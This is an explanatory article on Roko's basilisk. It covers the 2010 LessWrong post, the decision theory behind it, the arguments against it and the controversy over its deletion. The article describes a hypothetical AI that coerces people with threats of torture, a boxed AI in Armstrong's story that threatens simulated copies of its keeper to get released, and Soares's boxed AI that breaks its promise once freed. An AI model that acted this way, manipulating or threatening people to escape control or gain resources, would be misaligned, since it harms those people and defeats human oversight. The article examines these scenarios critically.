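# Roko's basilisk: the 2010 argument that a future AI might punish those who did not help create it

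## What did Roko argue, and what ideas did he build on?

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future artificial superintelligence that means well but punishes people who knew it could exist and gave too little towards building it. A user called Roko posted the argument on the forum LessWrong on 23 July 2010. The punishment would come long after people had decided how much to give, so it could not directly change their decisions, but the expectation of it might. Somebody in 2010 who foresaw the punishment would have a reason to give more, and more money would make the AI more likely to exist.

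A commenter on Roko's post compared the idea to David Langford's short story "BLIT", in which an image kills anyone who sees it. The comparison fits because the threat, if it works at all, applies only to people who have thought of it. In February 2011, another user coined the name "Roko's basilisk". In European legend, a basilisk is a serpent that also kills anyone who sees it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, started LessWrong in 2009. He had earlier founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small research organisation funded by donations. Its supporters expected somebody to build an AI far more capable than any human, and feared that it would destroy humanity as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. They therefore saw it as an existential risk ("x-risk" on the forum), a danger to the survival of the species, and many of them thought that reducing such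 risks mattered more than anything else a person could do. In January 2010 Yudkowsky called the period "crunch time for the entire human species". *Roko's basilisk*, an article on the sceptics' site RationalWiki, records that SIAI at one time claimed to save eight lives per dollar. Anna Salamon of SIAI said in 2014 that her own estimate had fallen since 2009. For some readers, how much of their income they owed to the cause was a practical question. One donor wrote in April 2010 of working as a programmer and "donating as much as possible to SIAI".

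SIAI's aim was a "friendly" AI, by which Yudkowsky meant one that preserves what humans value, whether or not it is pleasant or obedient. In 2004 he published a proposal for the goal such an AI should have, called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Under CEV, the AI should do what humanity would want if humans knew more and had thought for longer. Yudkowsky has since said that the proposal was already obsolete the year it came out, but people were still discussing it as the plan in 2010, and Roko aimed his argument at it.

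### Playing against a copy of yourself

The argument also relies on some decision theory, which is quickest to introduce through the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without communicating. If both cooperate, each gets $10. If both defect, each gets $1. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets $15 and the cooperator gets nothing.

Now suppose the other player is an exact copy of you, running the same thought process on the same information. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the most popular theory among academic specialists, you should pick the act whose causal effects are best. Your choice has no causal effect on your copy's choice, so you treat your copy's choice as fixed. If the copy cooperates, you get $15 by defecting and $10 by cooperating. If the copy defects, you get $1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. If p is the probability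 that the copy cooperates, cooperating is worth 10p dollars on average and defecting is worth 14p + 1, which is more for any value of p. So you defect. Your copy reasons the same way and defects too, and you each get $1.

Two of the four outcomes in this calculation cannot happen, because exact copies make the same move. The players can only get $10 each or $1 each, and a player who notices that will cooperate. Logical decision theories turn this observation into a rule that you should choose as if you were settling the output of your decision procedure everywhere it runs, including in your copy and in anyone's accurate prediction of you. Yudkowsky's version was timeless decision theory (TDT), and the cryptographer Wei Dai developed another, updateless decision theory (UDT).

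The match does not have to be perfect. Suppose the other player runs nearly the same procedure and makes the same move as you with probability q, whichever move you make. Cooperating is then worth 10q and defecting 15 − 14q, so cooperating is better once q passes 0.625. The argument depends on your choice really being correlated with the other player's, and on both of you knowing it.

Newcomb's problem is the other standard case. A near-perfect predictor shows you a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. It has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. CDT recommends taking both, since the contents of the boxes are already fixed. A logical decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, since people who reason that way are the ones who get the $1 million.

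Combining the two puzzles gives acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents who cannot affect each other but can each predict what the other will do. I cooperate because I predict that you will cooperate if, and only if, I do. The parties could live in different centuries. These ideas were still being developed in 2010. Yudkowsky's long paper on TDT left the formal statement of the algorithm for later, and many decision theorists outside LessWrong never accepted the approach. One of them, Wolfgang Schwarz, explains the standard view in a critical review of a later paper by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. On that view, it would be better to be irrational in some situations, and Schwarz's first example is blackmail.

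### Blackmail with perfect predictors

Months before Roko's post, people around SIAI were asking whether agents that could trade by predicting each other could also threaten each other that way. In March 2010, Stuart Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation* described a model that Yudkowsky had presented at an SIAI workshop on decision theory. In the model, a baron and a countess have had an affair. The baron can reveal it or stay silent, and the countess can pay hush money or refuse. Revealing the affair lowers each one's utility by 100 units, and paying hush money transfers 10 units from the countess to the baron.

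The countess has two options. The baron moves second and can choose among four policies. A policy fixes his response to each of her options. The two have exchanged source code, so the countess knows the baron's policy and picks her best reply to it.

| Baron's policy | Countess's best reply | Result (baron, countess) |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal only if she pays | Refuse | 0, 0 |
| Reveal whatever she does | Refuse | −100, −100 |
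| Stay silent whatever she does | Refuse | 0, 0 |
| Reveal only if she refuses | Pay | 10, −10 |

The last policy, blackmail, is the only one that earns the baron anything. Exposure would hurt him as badly as it would hurt the countess, but the threat works because she pays and he never has to carry it out. Armstrong pointed out that the baron could add any self-destructive horror to the threat without suffering for it.

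The example depends on precommitment, in which the baron binds himself beforehand to an act he would not want to perform when the time came. It also requires the countess to treat the baron's policy as fixed, while he does not treat hers that way. The first commenter under Armstrong's post asked what would stop the countess from precommitting never to give in, a question that came up again in force after July.

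Roko's scenario puts time between the two parties. Say Alice is alive now and Bob is a program that somebody will run in thirty years. Bob's code produces things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum, and things she hates if she has not. If Alice knows the code exactly and is certain that it will run, then she knows what is coming, and Bob never has to send a message. This is acausal blackmail. It makes a difference which decision theory Bob follows. A Bob who followed CDT would see that Alice's choice was over and that hurting her gained nothing, and Alice could read as much in the code. A Bob with a logical decision theory treats the decision to punish and Alice's prediction of that decision as one and the same output, so he at least looks capable of the threat. (Whether even that Bob would carry it out is a separate dispute.)

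### The altruist's burden

On 22 July, the day before the famous post, Roko published *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden*, which does not involve a vengeful AI. It discusses why doing good is so bad for the person who does it. Roko argued that markets pay people for producing things that others want, but nothing comparable pays them for effective charity. The benefits go to billions of strangers, who each gain too little to notice, while the altruist's friends, partner and children are harmed by it, notice and retaliate. Political economists use the same logic to explain how a small lobby beats a large public, with the altruist's friends and family here being the small group with a lot at stake.

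The evidence in the 22 July post was partly personal. Roko described strained relations with family and friends, and mentioned somebody "vitally important" to the existential-risk movement whose partner was pressing them to be less involved. RationalWiki's editors retell this as partners threatening to leave donors who gave away too much of the couple's money, but Roko's anecdote does not mention money. Roko also cited a few psychology studies on status and courtship, but admitted they were only weak evidence. Several unpersuaded commenters thought that the trouble came from futurist causes, which strike outsiders as weird, and that a person could give 5 or 10 per cent of their income to an ordinary charity without suffering for it.

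Two details came up again the next day. Roko had remarked in passing that he knew of nobody who had given 99.5 per cent of their disposable income to any charity. When a commenter asked how anyone could spend all their money on getting a friendly AI sooner, somebody had replied that it was easy to do by donating 100 per cent of your disposable income to SIAI.

### The post of 23 July

The second post was titled "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". Yudkowsky deleted it within hours. RationalWiki kept a copy, which the anthropologist Beth Singler cites in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018). But the text circulates mostly as quotations of the central paragraph about punishment, a remark about somebody's nightmares, and a few of Roko's replies to commenters. People know the lottery scheme in the title mainly through paraphrase.

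Roko began by supposing that the "singularity", the point at which AI rapidly surpasses human ability, goes well and produces a singleton, a single AI with no rival able to check it, whose goal is CEV. Because this AI cares about human welfare, it has a stake in its own creation. RationalWiki's editors explain this stake in terms of speed, since more than 150,000 people die every day and a year's delay would mean some 55 million deaths that a friendly AI might have prevented. Roko himself wrote that more donations would raise the chance of the good outcome happening at all.

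Roko argued that an AI that does not exist yet could bring in donations by being the kind of AI that punishes those who hold back, because donors who work this out in advance will give more to escape punishment. The singleton, Roko wrote, may have precommitted to punish "all potential donors who knew about existential risks" and gave less than 100 per cent of their disposable income. Roko thought CEV might do this "if it were an acausal decision-maker", meaning if it reasoned like the second Bob.

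The idea got its name from the next step in the argument, that knowing about the threat puts a person at risk. An incentive works only on somebody who expects it. Punishing people who have never heard of existential risk would therefore achieve nothing, and Roko expected them to enjoy a world of "fun and plenty". People who know the stakes are exposed, and those who have thought about the punishment itself are the most exposed, because they can model the AI well enough for its policy to affect their choices. Roko noted that you might decide to give more just to be safe, but that thinking this way makes you a more likely target.

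Roko anticipated the doubt that anyone would really change their behaviour over this, and answered that one person at SIAI had already worried about it to the point of "terrible nightmares". So the idea was not Roko's alone. According to RationalWiki, people at SIAI were discussing something like it by July 2010, when Roko was an intern there.

Another commenter thought that even one in a billion was too high a probability for such an AI. Roko asked why the probability should be so low, and added that the stakes, 10^50 future lives, could outweigh it anyway. On those figures, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would save an expected 10^48 lives, or 10^39 after dividing by a billion. By this reasoning, almost no threat is too improbable to matter if the assumed stakes are large enough. This is a weakness in the argument, because one could assume the same stakes for an AI that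 punishes people for donating.

Roko was not consistent about who would suffer. His stated rule covers every informed person who gave less than everything, which, by his own remark the day before, was probably all of them. A few lines later, he limits the victims to "a significant fraction of current existential risk reducers (say, the least generous half)". His case also differs from the baron's. In Armstrong's model, the countess always pays and the threat is never carried out. Roko expected many donors to fall short, so his AI would have to inflict the suffering, and its victims would be the people who had helped it most after the few who gave everything.

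The central paragraph of Roko's post does not mention simulations, although most people who have heard of the basilisk will remember the AI torturing a simulation of you. It describes a future world that would be "a living hell" for people who were reducing existential risk in 2010, which reads most naturally as meaning that they would still be alive when the AI arrives. RationalWiki's editors do write that the AI might simulate people, first to predict them and then to punish them. But they also note that Roko did not use the argument that you might yourself be the simulation, which Armstrong had introduced on LessWrong in February 2010 in a post about an AI talking its way out of confinement. The simulated victim appears mostly in later retellings, where it allows the AI to punish people who have died, which Roko's version did not require.

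### Buying a ticket

Roko's proposed solution to this problem, the quantum billionaire trick, relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky had defended at length on LessWrong. On this view, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of the universe. If a gamble depends on quantum events, a version of you wins in some branch. Yudkowsky also held that these versions of you are all you in every sense that matters.

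Roko therefore proposed buying a lottery ticket and firmly committing to give all the winnings to AI research. In nearly every branch, you lose only the price of the ticket. In a few, you become enormously rich and give all the winnings away. According to RationalWiki, the precommitment would count as holding up your end of the acausal bargain, so you would escape punishment in every branch. The plan also included acausal trade with unfriendly AIs in other branches. When a commenter asked whether Roko was really doing this, Roko answered "sure".

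The post of 22 July helps explain the attraction. Giving away everything you earn tries your partner's patience and loses you your friends' respect, whereas buying a lottery ticket doesn't end relationships. The trick would let a donor be totally committed in a handful of branches and live a normal life in the others.

The trick is a poor way to fund research because lotteries pay out less than they take in. If you weight each branch by its probability, the cause receives less than if the donor had given it the price of the ticket. The trick can only work if the AI rewards the commitment and ignores the money, and an AI that punishes people to raise money has no obvious reason to do that.

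### Which side Roko was on

Roko suggested the lottery ticket to individual donors. He advised the people who meant to design the AI not to give it this goal, because something is wrong with CEV if it leads to such a punishment. He called the punishment unjust in an "oh-so-very utilitarian" way, meaning that an AI weighing costs and benefits across all of humanity could accept the torment of some donors as a fair exchange for better odds of survival.

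The comments leave little doubt that Roko wanted SIAI to build a different AI, though many later accounts say he urged people to donate and help build the one he described. One reader objected that threats of torture would not bring in donations and would be more likely to send a mob to storm SIAI's gates. Roko agreed, and put himself "on the side of the mob with pitchforks". He proposed replacing CEV with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers".

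## Would a future AI have any reason to carry out the threat?

The strongest version of Roko's argument is a story about Alice and Bob, where Bob stands for the future AI. Alice knows Bob's code exactly and is certain that somebody will run it. An article on the basilisk at the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, explains that her model of Bob therefore works like a second copy of him, so their decisions are correlated, like those of identical players in the prisoner's dilemma. If she also treats his policy as fixed, she will give in to his threat. But nobody in 2010 knew the code of a future superintelligence, and a real AI might not have any reason to behave like Bob.

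### Punishing people after the fact

By the time the AI exists, people have already either donated to help create it or not. Punishing those who didn't uses resources and cannot increase past donations. Commenters on LessWrong rejected Roko's argument for this reason, and the objection is decisive under causal decision theory. On Reddit in 2014, Yudkowsky called this objection the "most blatant obstacle" to the basilisk.

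He did not think this was enough, though. Causal decision theory also tells you to defect against your own copy in a prisoner's dilemma. Anyone who rejects that advice because the two choices are correlated cannot then rely on the theory to dismiss blackmail. An AI that uses a logical decision theory might still carry out the threat.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives a reason to think that an AI that started out with CDT would not rewrite itself into one that punishes. A CDT agent will bind itself to a course of action if that improves later predictions about it, but not for the sake of predictions already made, which it cannot affect. Alice made her prediction before Bob existed, so a CDT Bob would never adopt the punishment to influence it. Bob's designers would have to build the punishment in, and Roko was telling them not to.

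Yudkowsky said it was obvious to him that no AI following CEV would torture people for having heard of Roko's idea, because threats and torture go against what humans want. Roko's utilitarian answer was that the lives saved could outweigh the suffering, but this holds only if the punishment brings in donations.

### A guess about the AI is not enough

Yudkowsky's more serious objection was that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail, even if they were trying to. An AI that wants donations does best if people believe it will punish them but it never does, because it then gets the money without using resources on punishment. It therefore has a reason to punish only if its targets could have told a real threat from a bluff. Yudkowsky allowed that this kind of blackmail might work between two AIs with very detailed knowledge of each other.

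Soares later made the general point with a promise instead of a threat. Suppose an unfriendly AI locked in a box offers you half the universe for its freedom. You inspect its code, which you only partly understand, estimate a 50 per cent chance that it will keep its word, and let it out. An AI that meant to cheat would have looked the same to you, so you would have freed it too, and it would have the whole universe instead of half. Once free, the AI can see that your choice did not depend on whether it would keep its word, so it doesn't give you your half.

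Suppose 1,000 people know of the basilisk's threat. The AI gains 5 units of value from each person who helps and loses 1 unit for each person it punishes for not helping.

| Situation | Helpers if the AI would not punish | Helpers if it would | AI's total without punishing | AI's total with punishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can tell what the AI's real policy is | 100 | 300 | 500 | 800 |
| People act on a guess they cannot check | 300 | 300 | 1,500 | 800 |
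| The threat moves nobody | 100 | 100 | 500 | −400 |

When people can see whether the AI will actually punish, punishing leaves it 300 units better off, because the 200 extra helpers bring in 1,000 units and punishing the other 700 people uses 700. When people can only guess, 300 of them help whatever the AI later does, so punishing uses 700 units and gains it nothing. If the threat persuades nobody to help, punishing uses 900 units.

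Even in the favourable case, the policy produces a net gain only if the number of helpers rises above 250. A benevolent AI would also have to count its victims' suffering as a loss, and if that brings the loss from punishing one person above about 1.43 units, the gain disappears.

A defender of the basilisk could answer that partial knowledge is sometimes enough. In Newcomb's problem with the usual sums, it is better to leave the $1,000 behind once the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. Roko also assumed enormous stakes. If each helper is worth 1,000 units instead of 5, the gain from ten extra helpers would outweigh the loss from punishing everybody else.

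But there must be some extra helpers, meaning people who would have acted differently if the AI's actual policy had been different. Roko's readers were working from a general argument about what a benevolent AI might do, and they would have found it just as frightening, or just as silly, if the AI that eventually arrived was going to be merciful. Soares thinks a superintelligence could become extremely confident about whether people had been responding to its actual policy. Discussing whether an AI might leave humanity a single star system, roughly 10^−24 of the resources within reach, he argued that it could push the probability that the humans had been responding to its future conduct below that figure. It would only have to establish that they had not examined anything that would have revealed that conduct.

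### Targets who refuse

Even someone who knew Bob's code could decide never to give in, and a Bob who foresaw that would gain nothing by threatening them. Yudkowsky said in 2010 that there was an "obvious equilibrium" in which people accept acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignore all acausal blackmail. He admitted that proving it would have to wait for a better version of TDT.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a case called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target. She has written a program that will publish it unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1 million. She cannot stop the program herself once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the target will pay.

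An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) who gets the blackmail letter compares losing $1,000 with losing $1 million, and pays. The blackmailer sent the letter because she knew it would. An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) reasons that the blackmailer will have predicted whatever it now decides. It refuses, because an agent that pays loses $1,000 and one that refuses almost certainly never gets a letter.

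FDT sometimes recommends paying. If the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability e, refusing costs $1,000,000 × e on average, while paying costs $1,000. At an error rate of 0.09 per cent, refusing costs $900 on average and is still the better policy. Above 0.1 per cent, paying is better. An FDT agent would also pay a blackmailer who started the program without making any prediction.

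Soares and Fallenstein describe a harder case, retro blackmail. A researcher obtains the original source code of a wealthy AI and prepares a virus that will cost him and the AI $150 million each unless the AI pays him $100 million. He will release the virus only if he is confident that the AI will pay. Before he decides, the AI can rewrite itself so that it would refuse to pay.

A CDT agent turns down the rewrite. The researcher bases his prediction on the old code, which the agent can no longer affect, and the agent wants to remain able to pay $100 million rather than lose $150 million. It might even pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite. An agent with a logical decision theory expects the old code to reason the same way it does now. It accepts the rewrite, the researcher predicts this, and he never releases the virus. This is a difficulty for the basilisk argument because the AI needs a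 logical decision theory to have any reason to punish, but a target who follows the same kind of theory would refuse to give in.

Most donors do not follow FDT, and a threat could still work on those who would give in. But refusing doesn't require a new decision theory. Schwarz points out that a CDT agent so proud that they would rather be ruined than submit is as poor a target as an FDT agent.

Schwarz nevertheless thinks FDT gives terrible advice to someone already facing blackmail. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying a highly reliable blackmailer $1, and you know you will never be in this position again. Schwarz calls it insane to refuse, since not being blackmailed is no longer one of your options. He concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

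The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar complaint in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), using a thought experiment about a bomb. You must take one of two boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it, and the right one costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases has left a note saying that she put the bomb in the left box because she expected you to take the right one. Functional decision theory recommends the left box. MacAskill thinks that when you know for certain what each option leads to, any sensible theory should recommend the better one. He would judge the act of paying a blackmailer separately from the person who pays, so paying can be the right act even if it is best to be someone who refuses.

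Abram Demski, who works on decision theory, replied that you have to evaluate a policy across all the ways people could come to face the choice. A policy of going left kills you once in a trillion trillion cases, while a policy of going right costs you $100 almost every time.

I would not expect this dispute to end soon, and neither, apparently, do the people in it.

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, made a new case against the theory in June 2026. In July, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* described the debate as an impasse between people with deeply held intuitions.

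Schwarz's and MacAskill's cases have limited bearing on the basilisk because they describe people who know they are already in trouble. A reader of Roko's post has received no letter and cannot check whether any AI will ever punish anyone.

No general proof settles the matter either way. According to the Alignment Forum article, nobody has formally shown that any logical decision theory recommends giving in to blackmail, and nobody has formally defined an equilibrium without blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares show what FDT recommends in particular cases where they stipulate how the blackmailer behaves, and say they do not know whether it is the best possible theory. A general proof would need an exact account of what would follow if a decision procedure gave an output that it does not in fact give. Yudkowsky and Soares list this as an open problem, and the lack of such an account is one of Schwarz's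 main complaints.

### Who commits first

A reputation for refusing deters only blackmailers who pay attention to it. A blackmailer could instead commit to carrying out the threat no matter what, before finding out how the target would respond. The target could try to commit to refusing before the blackmailer commits. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) describes the general difficulty that agents want to commit as early as possible, but committing too early can be disastrous. If both sides commit, the blackmailer carries out the threat and nobody gains.

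Yudkowsky replies that only agents who respond foolishly to commitments get into such races. His example is the ultimatum game, in which two players divide $10 if they agree on a split and get nothing otherwise. He considers $5 each fair. If the other player demands $6, Yudkowsky agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the demand earns just under $5 on average. Committing to the demand earlier would not help the other player, because Yudkowsky's answer depends on the size of the demand, not on its timing. The policy also costs Yudkowsky money, since he averages about $3.33 against such a player, and it requires the players to have similar ideas of what is fair.

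The same method works against blackmail, where the fair payment is nothing. Armstrong's baron gains 10 units if the countess pays and loses 100 if he exposes them both, so he loses on average unless she pays more than about 91 per cent of the time. A superintelligence could lose far less by carrying out its threat. If it gains 5 units from each helper and loses 1 from each punishment, threatening people who would not otherwise have helped is profitable once more than one in six gives in, so people would have to refuse more often to make the threat unprofitable.

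*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an online essay, suggests that a civilisation should commit to refusing threats before it simulates any superintelligence that might make them. This does not settle what happens if the other side has committed first. The question of who commits first does not arise for a donor who cannot see what a future AI has committed to.

### AIs that would punish the opposite

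In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that you should believe in God even if you think God is unlikely to exist, because an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. A standard reply is that there are many possible gods, and some of them might punish the people who took Pascal's advice. Roko's appeal to 10^50 future lives is open to the same reply. An unfriendly AI might punish people who funded friendly AI research, since they made its creation less likely. An AI from a rival project might punish them for supporting a competitor. Another might punish anyone who gives in to blackmail, to make blackmail rarer.

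Let p be the probability of an AI that punishes you for not giving, q the probability of one that punishes you for giving, and L the harm that either would do. Giving makes sense as protection only if (p − q) × L is greater than what you give. A larger L strengthens the case for giving only if you have some reason to think that p is larger than q.

Almost any AI would benefit from having been created sooner, whatever its goals, so punishing people who held back might seem a natural policy. But each AI would want people to have supported the project that led to it, and in 2010 nobody knew which project that would be. Roko accepted this "many-gods" objection in 2020.

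### Punishing a simulation of you

In the popular version, the AI simulates people who died before it existed and punishes them, which means it would first have to reconstruct them. If only a person's emails and some photographs survive, the AI might produce a character who resembles that person, but it would have to invent most of the person's mind.

Even a perfect simulation threatens you personally only if you count it as yourself. Some philosophers think that a person survives wherever their memories and character continue, so the simulation could be you. Others think that you are a particular living body or brain, in which case the AI would be torturing somebody else. You might still want to prevent that, as you would the torture of any stranger.

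Armstrong's post of February 2010 avoids the question of identity. An AI confined to a box tells its keeper, Dave, that it will create several million conscious copies of him, all in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago. Any copy that refuses to let it out will suffer a thousand subjective years of torture. The AI then asks Dave how sure he is that he is outside the box. If there are N copies and none can tell that it is a copy, the chance that Dave is the original is 1/(N+1), which is less than one in a million if there are a million copies.

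This calculation assumes that Dave should consider himself equally likely to be each of the people he might be. The philosopher Adam Elga defended that assumption in 2004 with a story about Dr Evil, who learns that somebody has made a duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr Evil ought to surrender.

Nick Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument uses similar counting on a larger scale. If advanced civilisations run vast numbers of simulations of their ancestors, most people with experiences like ours are simulated, and we probably are too. Bostrom left open whether civilisations ever do this, since they might die out first or have no interest in it. In Armstrong's story, the AI tells Dave that it is running the copies, and he has to decide whether to believe it.

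In the basilisk version of this idea, you may already be a copy, reliving 2010 while the AI watches how much you donate. You would not need to wonder whether some later copy would be you. Even a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) would have a reason to donate, because the decision would come before the punishment and could prevent it.

However, simulating donors gives the AI no more reason to carry out the threat. The donors' money would be simulated too, so it could not bring the AI into existence any sooner. If Dave is the original, he can let the AI out of its box, but Roko's AI is already out. It would still do better if people believed in the simulations but it didn't run them, and to run convincing ones, it would still have to reconstruct people who may be long dead.

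Refusing also works here. Yudkowsky answered Armstrong that he would always press the reset button, so any AI able to simulate him would know that the threat was useless. Another commenter suggested committing to have a future friendly AI replay the same scene many times and throw a surprise party for every copy of you that refused. If it runs M of these replays, the chance that you are one of the copies facing torture falls to N/(N+M+1).

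## Why was the post deleted, and what did the ban achieve?

Yudkowsky first told people to ignore acausal blackmail in a furious comment under Roko's post. "Listen to me very closely, you idiot," he wrote, and put his main points in capital letters. He said he banned the post because it could give people "horrible nightmares" and give distant superintelligences a motive to carry out blackmail against anyone foolish enough to think about them in sufficient detail.

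### Five years of deletions

According to RationalWiki, Yudkowsky removed the post and all the comments within four hours. In the notice he left, he wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He added that this harm would justify removing the post even if nothing in it was true, "which is hopefully the case". He told people to stop discussing the subject and said that any comments about it would also be deleted.

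Roko then deleted everything else he had posted on LessWrong and left. When he returned briefly a few months later, he wrote, "I wish I had never learned about any of these ideas." He even regretted finding the link that first led him to read about the singularity. He thought a moment's carelessness with such ideas could do a person enormous harm, and he put the probability at about 1 in 500.

By December 2010, Roko wanted the post to stay offline. He said so in *Best career models for doing research?*, a LessWrong thread about academic jobs that turned into a long argument about the deletion. He argued that discussing the idea did great harm and little good, and that an author had the right to retract his own work. Another commenter replied that moderators were also deleting other people's writing, and that this was censorship whatever Roko now thought.

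Some of those people didn't know their comments had been deleted, because LessWrong's software still showed deleted comments to the people who wrote them. One user became suspicious only because nobody was replying.

The user waitingforgodel had promised to raise existential risk by 0.0001 per cent each time a moderator censored a post. With about 7 billion people alive, an extra one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 7,000 expected deaths. The plan was to email right-wing bloggers in the hope of getting harmful regulation passed, and in December waitingforgodel reported sending one such email. Another commenter asked how anyone could estimate an email's effect so precisely. Yudkowsky replied, "The Singularity Institute does not negotiate with terrorists," and warned that LessWrong would ask people who reposted deleted comments to leave.

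This was blackmail by precommitment, much like the baron's. Yudkowsky followed his own advice and refused to give in, but waitingforgodel carried out the threat.

About two and a half years after Roko's post, Yudkowsky discussed the basilisk in an "uncensored" thread he started on Reddit. He tried to rename the argument "the Babyfucker". RationalWiki's editors complained that he kept telling people their arguments were flawed without explaining why. LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015 and published a wiki page about the argument, though moderators could still delete particularly poor discussions of it.

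### Yudkowsky's reasons in 2010 and 2014

Yudkowsky explained the deletion more fully in a Reddit discussion that *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* dates to August 2014. He said he had "very foolishly" yelled at Roko. He had never thought Roko was right about an AI following CEV, but he had immediately generalised from Roko's scenario to a whole class of similar ones, and he "was afraid some unknown variant of it might" be a real hazard. He argued that people could not benefit from reading about any of these scenarios, so it did not matter how plausible they were. He had also been shocked that someone who believed he had found an idea that would get people tortured for knowing it had promptly posted it publicly online.

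In the 2010 comment, quoted at length in the Alignment Forum article, Yudkowsky already doubted that anyone foolish enough to try to attract this kind of blackmail knew enough to succeed, and wrote, "I'm not sure I know the sufficient detail." He was also writing about superintelligences in general. He expected a friendly AI to cancel out the effects of their blackmail, so he evidently wasn't picturing the friendly AI as the blackmailer.

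Yudkowsky's 2010 and 2014 accounts differ most on how close Roko had come to something dangerous. In 2010, he wrote that Roko had done something that "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things". He was disheartened that people could be clever enough to come up with "a genuinely dangerous thought" but not clever enough to keep quiet about it. In 2014, he described the deletion as a precaution against a variant that, as far as he knew, nobody had found. His reasons for the deletion also changed. The nightmares were his first reason in 2010, and the notice cited the harm already done to readers. In 2014, his main reason was the lack of any benefit.

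Readers in 2010 had good reason to think that Yudkowsky believed the argument. He had told them that thinking about superintelligences in detail could give those superintelligences a motive to hurt them. He later called it an error not to have said that Roko's AI would never punish anyone. The ban also made this error hard to correct. As a commenter in *Best career models for doing research?* pointed out, once you understand why an idea is dangerous, it is too late to choose not to know it.

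The ban could even make the idea more frightening. If someone whose judgement you trust treats an idea as dangerous, you should think it somewhat more likely to be dangerous, and one commenter defended the ban on these grounds. Another LessWrong user later estimated that perhaps fewer than ten people believed in the basilisk, and that more people avoided it just in case because of how Yudkowsky had reacted.

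### Should he have left it alone?

The case for deleting the post starts from the concept of an information hazard. If an idea might harm the people who learn it and cannot benefit anyone, even a small probability of harm is a reason not to spread it. Yudkowsky compared posting the basilisk to the actions of the villains in the short story "BLIT", who spray a deadly image on walls without knowing whom it will kill.

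He applied the same rule to refutations, and thought experts should generally not discuss such ideas even to say what was wrong with them. When he explained in 2014 why the basilisk does not work, he did so "with some reluctance", because somebody cleverer might find a way round any obstacle he identified. This helps explain why he offered so few counterarguments to the people arguing with him on Reddit.

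One commenter in December 2010 also gave a reason for keeping the idea off LessWrong in particular. They argued that the basilisk could affect only people who already knew a good deal of obscure decision theory, and that most of them read LessWrong. Any discussion the ban drove elsewhere would mostly reach people in no danger from the idea.

Secrecy worked better in 2008, when the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the internet's domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers that computers use. He quietly gathered a group to fix it. Word got out before they had finished, but the delay probably limited the damage. Secrecy could help because Kaminsky had not already published the flaw, and his group needed to keep it quiet only until they had a fix. Roko's post was already public when Yudkowsky saw it, and nobody was working on a fix that would have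 made it safe to discuss.

Yudkowsky could leave the post up or delete it, knowing that people who had already read it would notice. Suppose each reader has the same probability p of being harmed. If N people would read the post when left up and M would read it after a deletion, the expected number of people harmed is pN if he leaves it up and pM if he deletes it. Deleting it helps only if M is smaller than N, whatever the value of p.

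Carl Shulman, a researcher who said Roko had drawn on garbled versions of his work, wrote in December 2010 that the deletion had led more people to read and think about the idea. He still suspected that knowing about it was bad for nearly everyone. If so, the deletion increased the harm it was meant to prevent. Shulman said Yudkowsky recognised the mistake too, though another commenter took this to mean only that Yudkowsky should have asked Roko privately to take the post down. According to RationalWiki, Yudkowsky later called removing it "a huge mistake".

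The ban is a clear example of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. The Alignment Forum article quotes Nick Bostrom's paper on information hazards, where he writes that often "the best response is no response", meaning that people should carry on as though the hazard did not exist. If Yudkowsky had done this, readers might have voted Roko's post down and forgotten it, as they usually did with other strange posts on LessWrong.

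When the ban ended, a commenter on LessWrong replied that we hear about censorship only when it fails, so it might work 99 per cent of the time. The commenter's example was a filter on Reddit's technology forum that removed every post about the carmaker Tesla for over a year before anybody noticed. This is a good reason not to conclude from one notorious failure that suppression never works. But the filter worked because it was inconspicuous, whereas Yudkowsky deleted a well-known member's post after shouting at him in capital letters.

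A moderator who thought secrecy was necessary could also have handled the deletion better. One commenter in *Best career models for doing research?* suggested publishing a safe description of what was off limits, explaining why as far as possible, and setting up a private mailing list that people could ask to join. Yudkowsky offered none of this in his notice. David Gerard, a RationalWiki editor, said the deletion had made LessWrong "the sort of place where posts get disappeared", and thought it had badly damaged people's trust. A commenter with legal training was less concerned because a website owner has far less power than a government and people could discuss the idea elsewhere.

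### What the ban removed

Deleting Roko's post also removed the comments under it, including many objections to the argument. Moderators later deleted comments in other threads, and most of those were also counterarguments. Yudkowsky's reasoning assumed that discussing the basilisk had no benefit, but the deletions took away the material most likely to reassure people who were already frightened.

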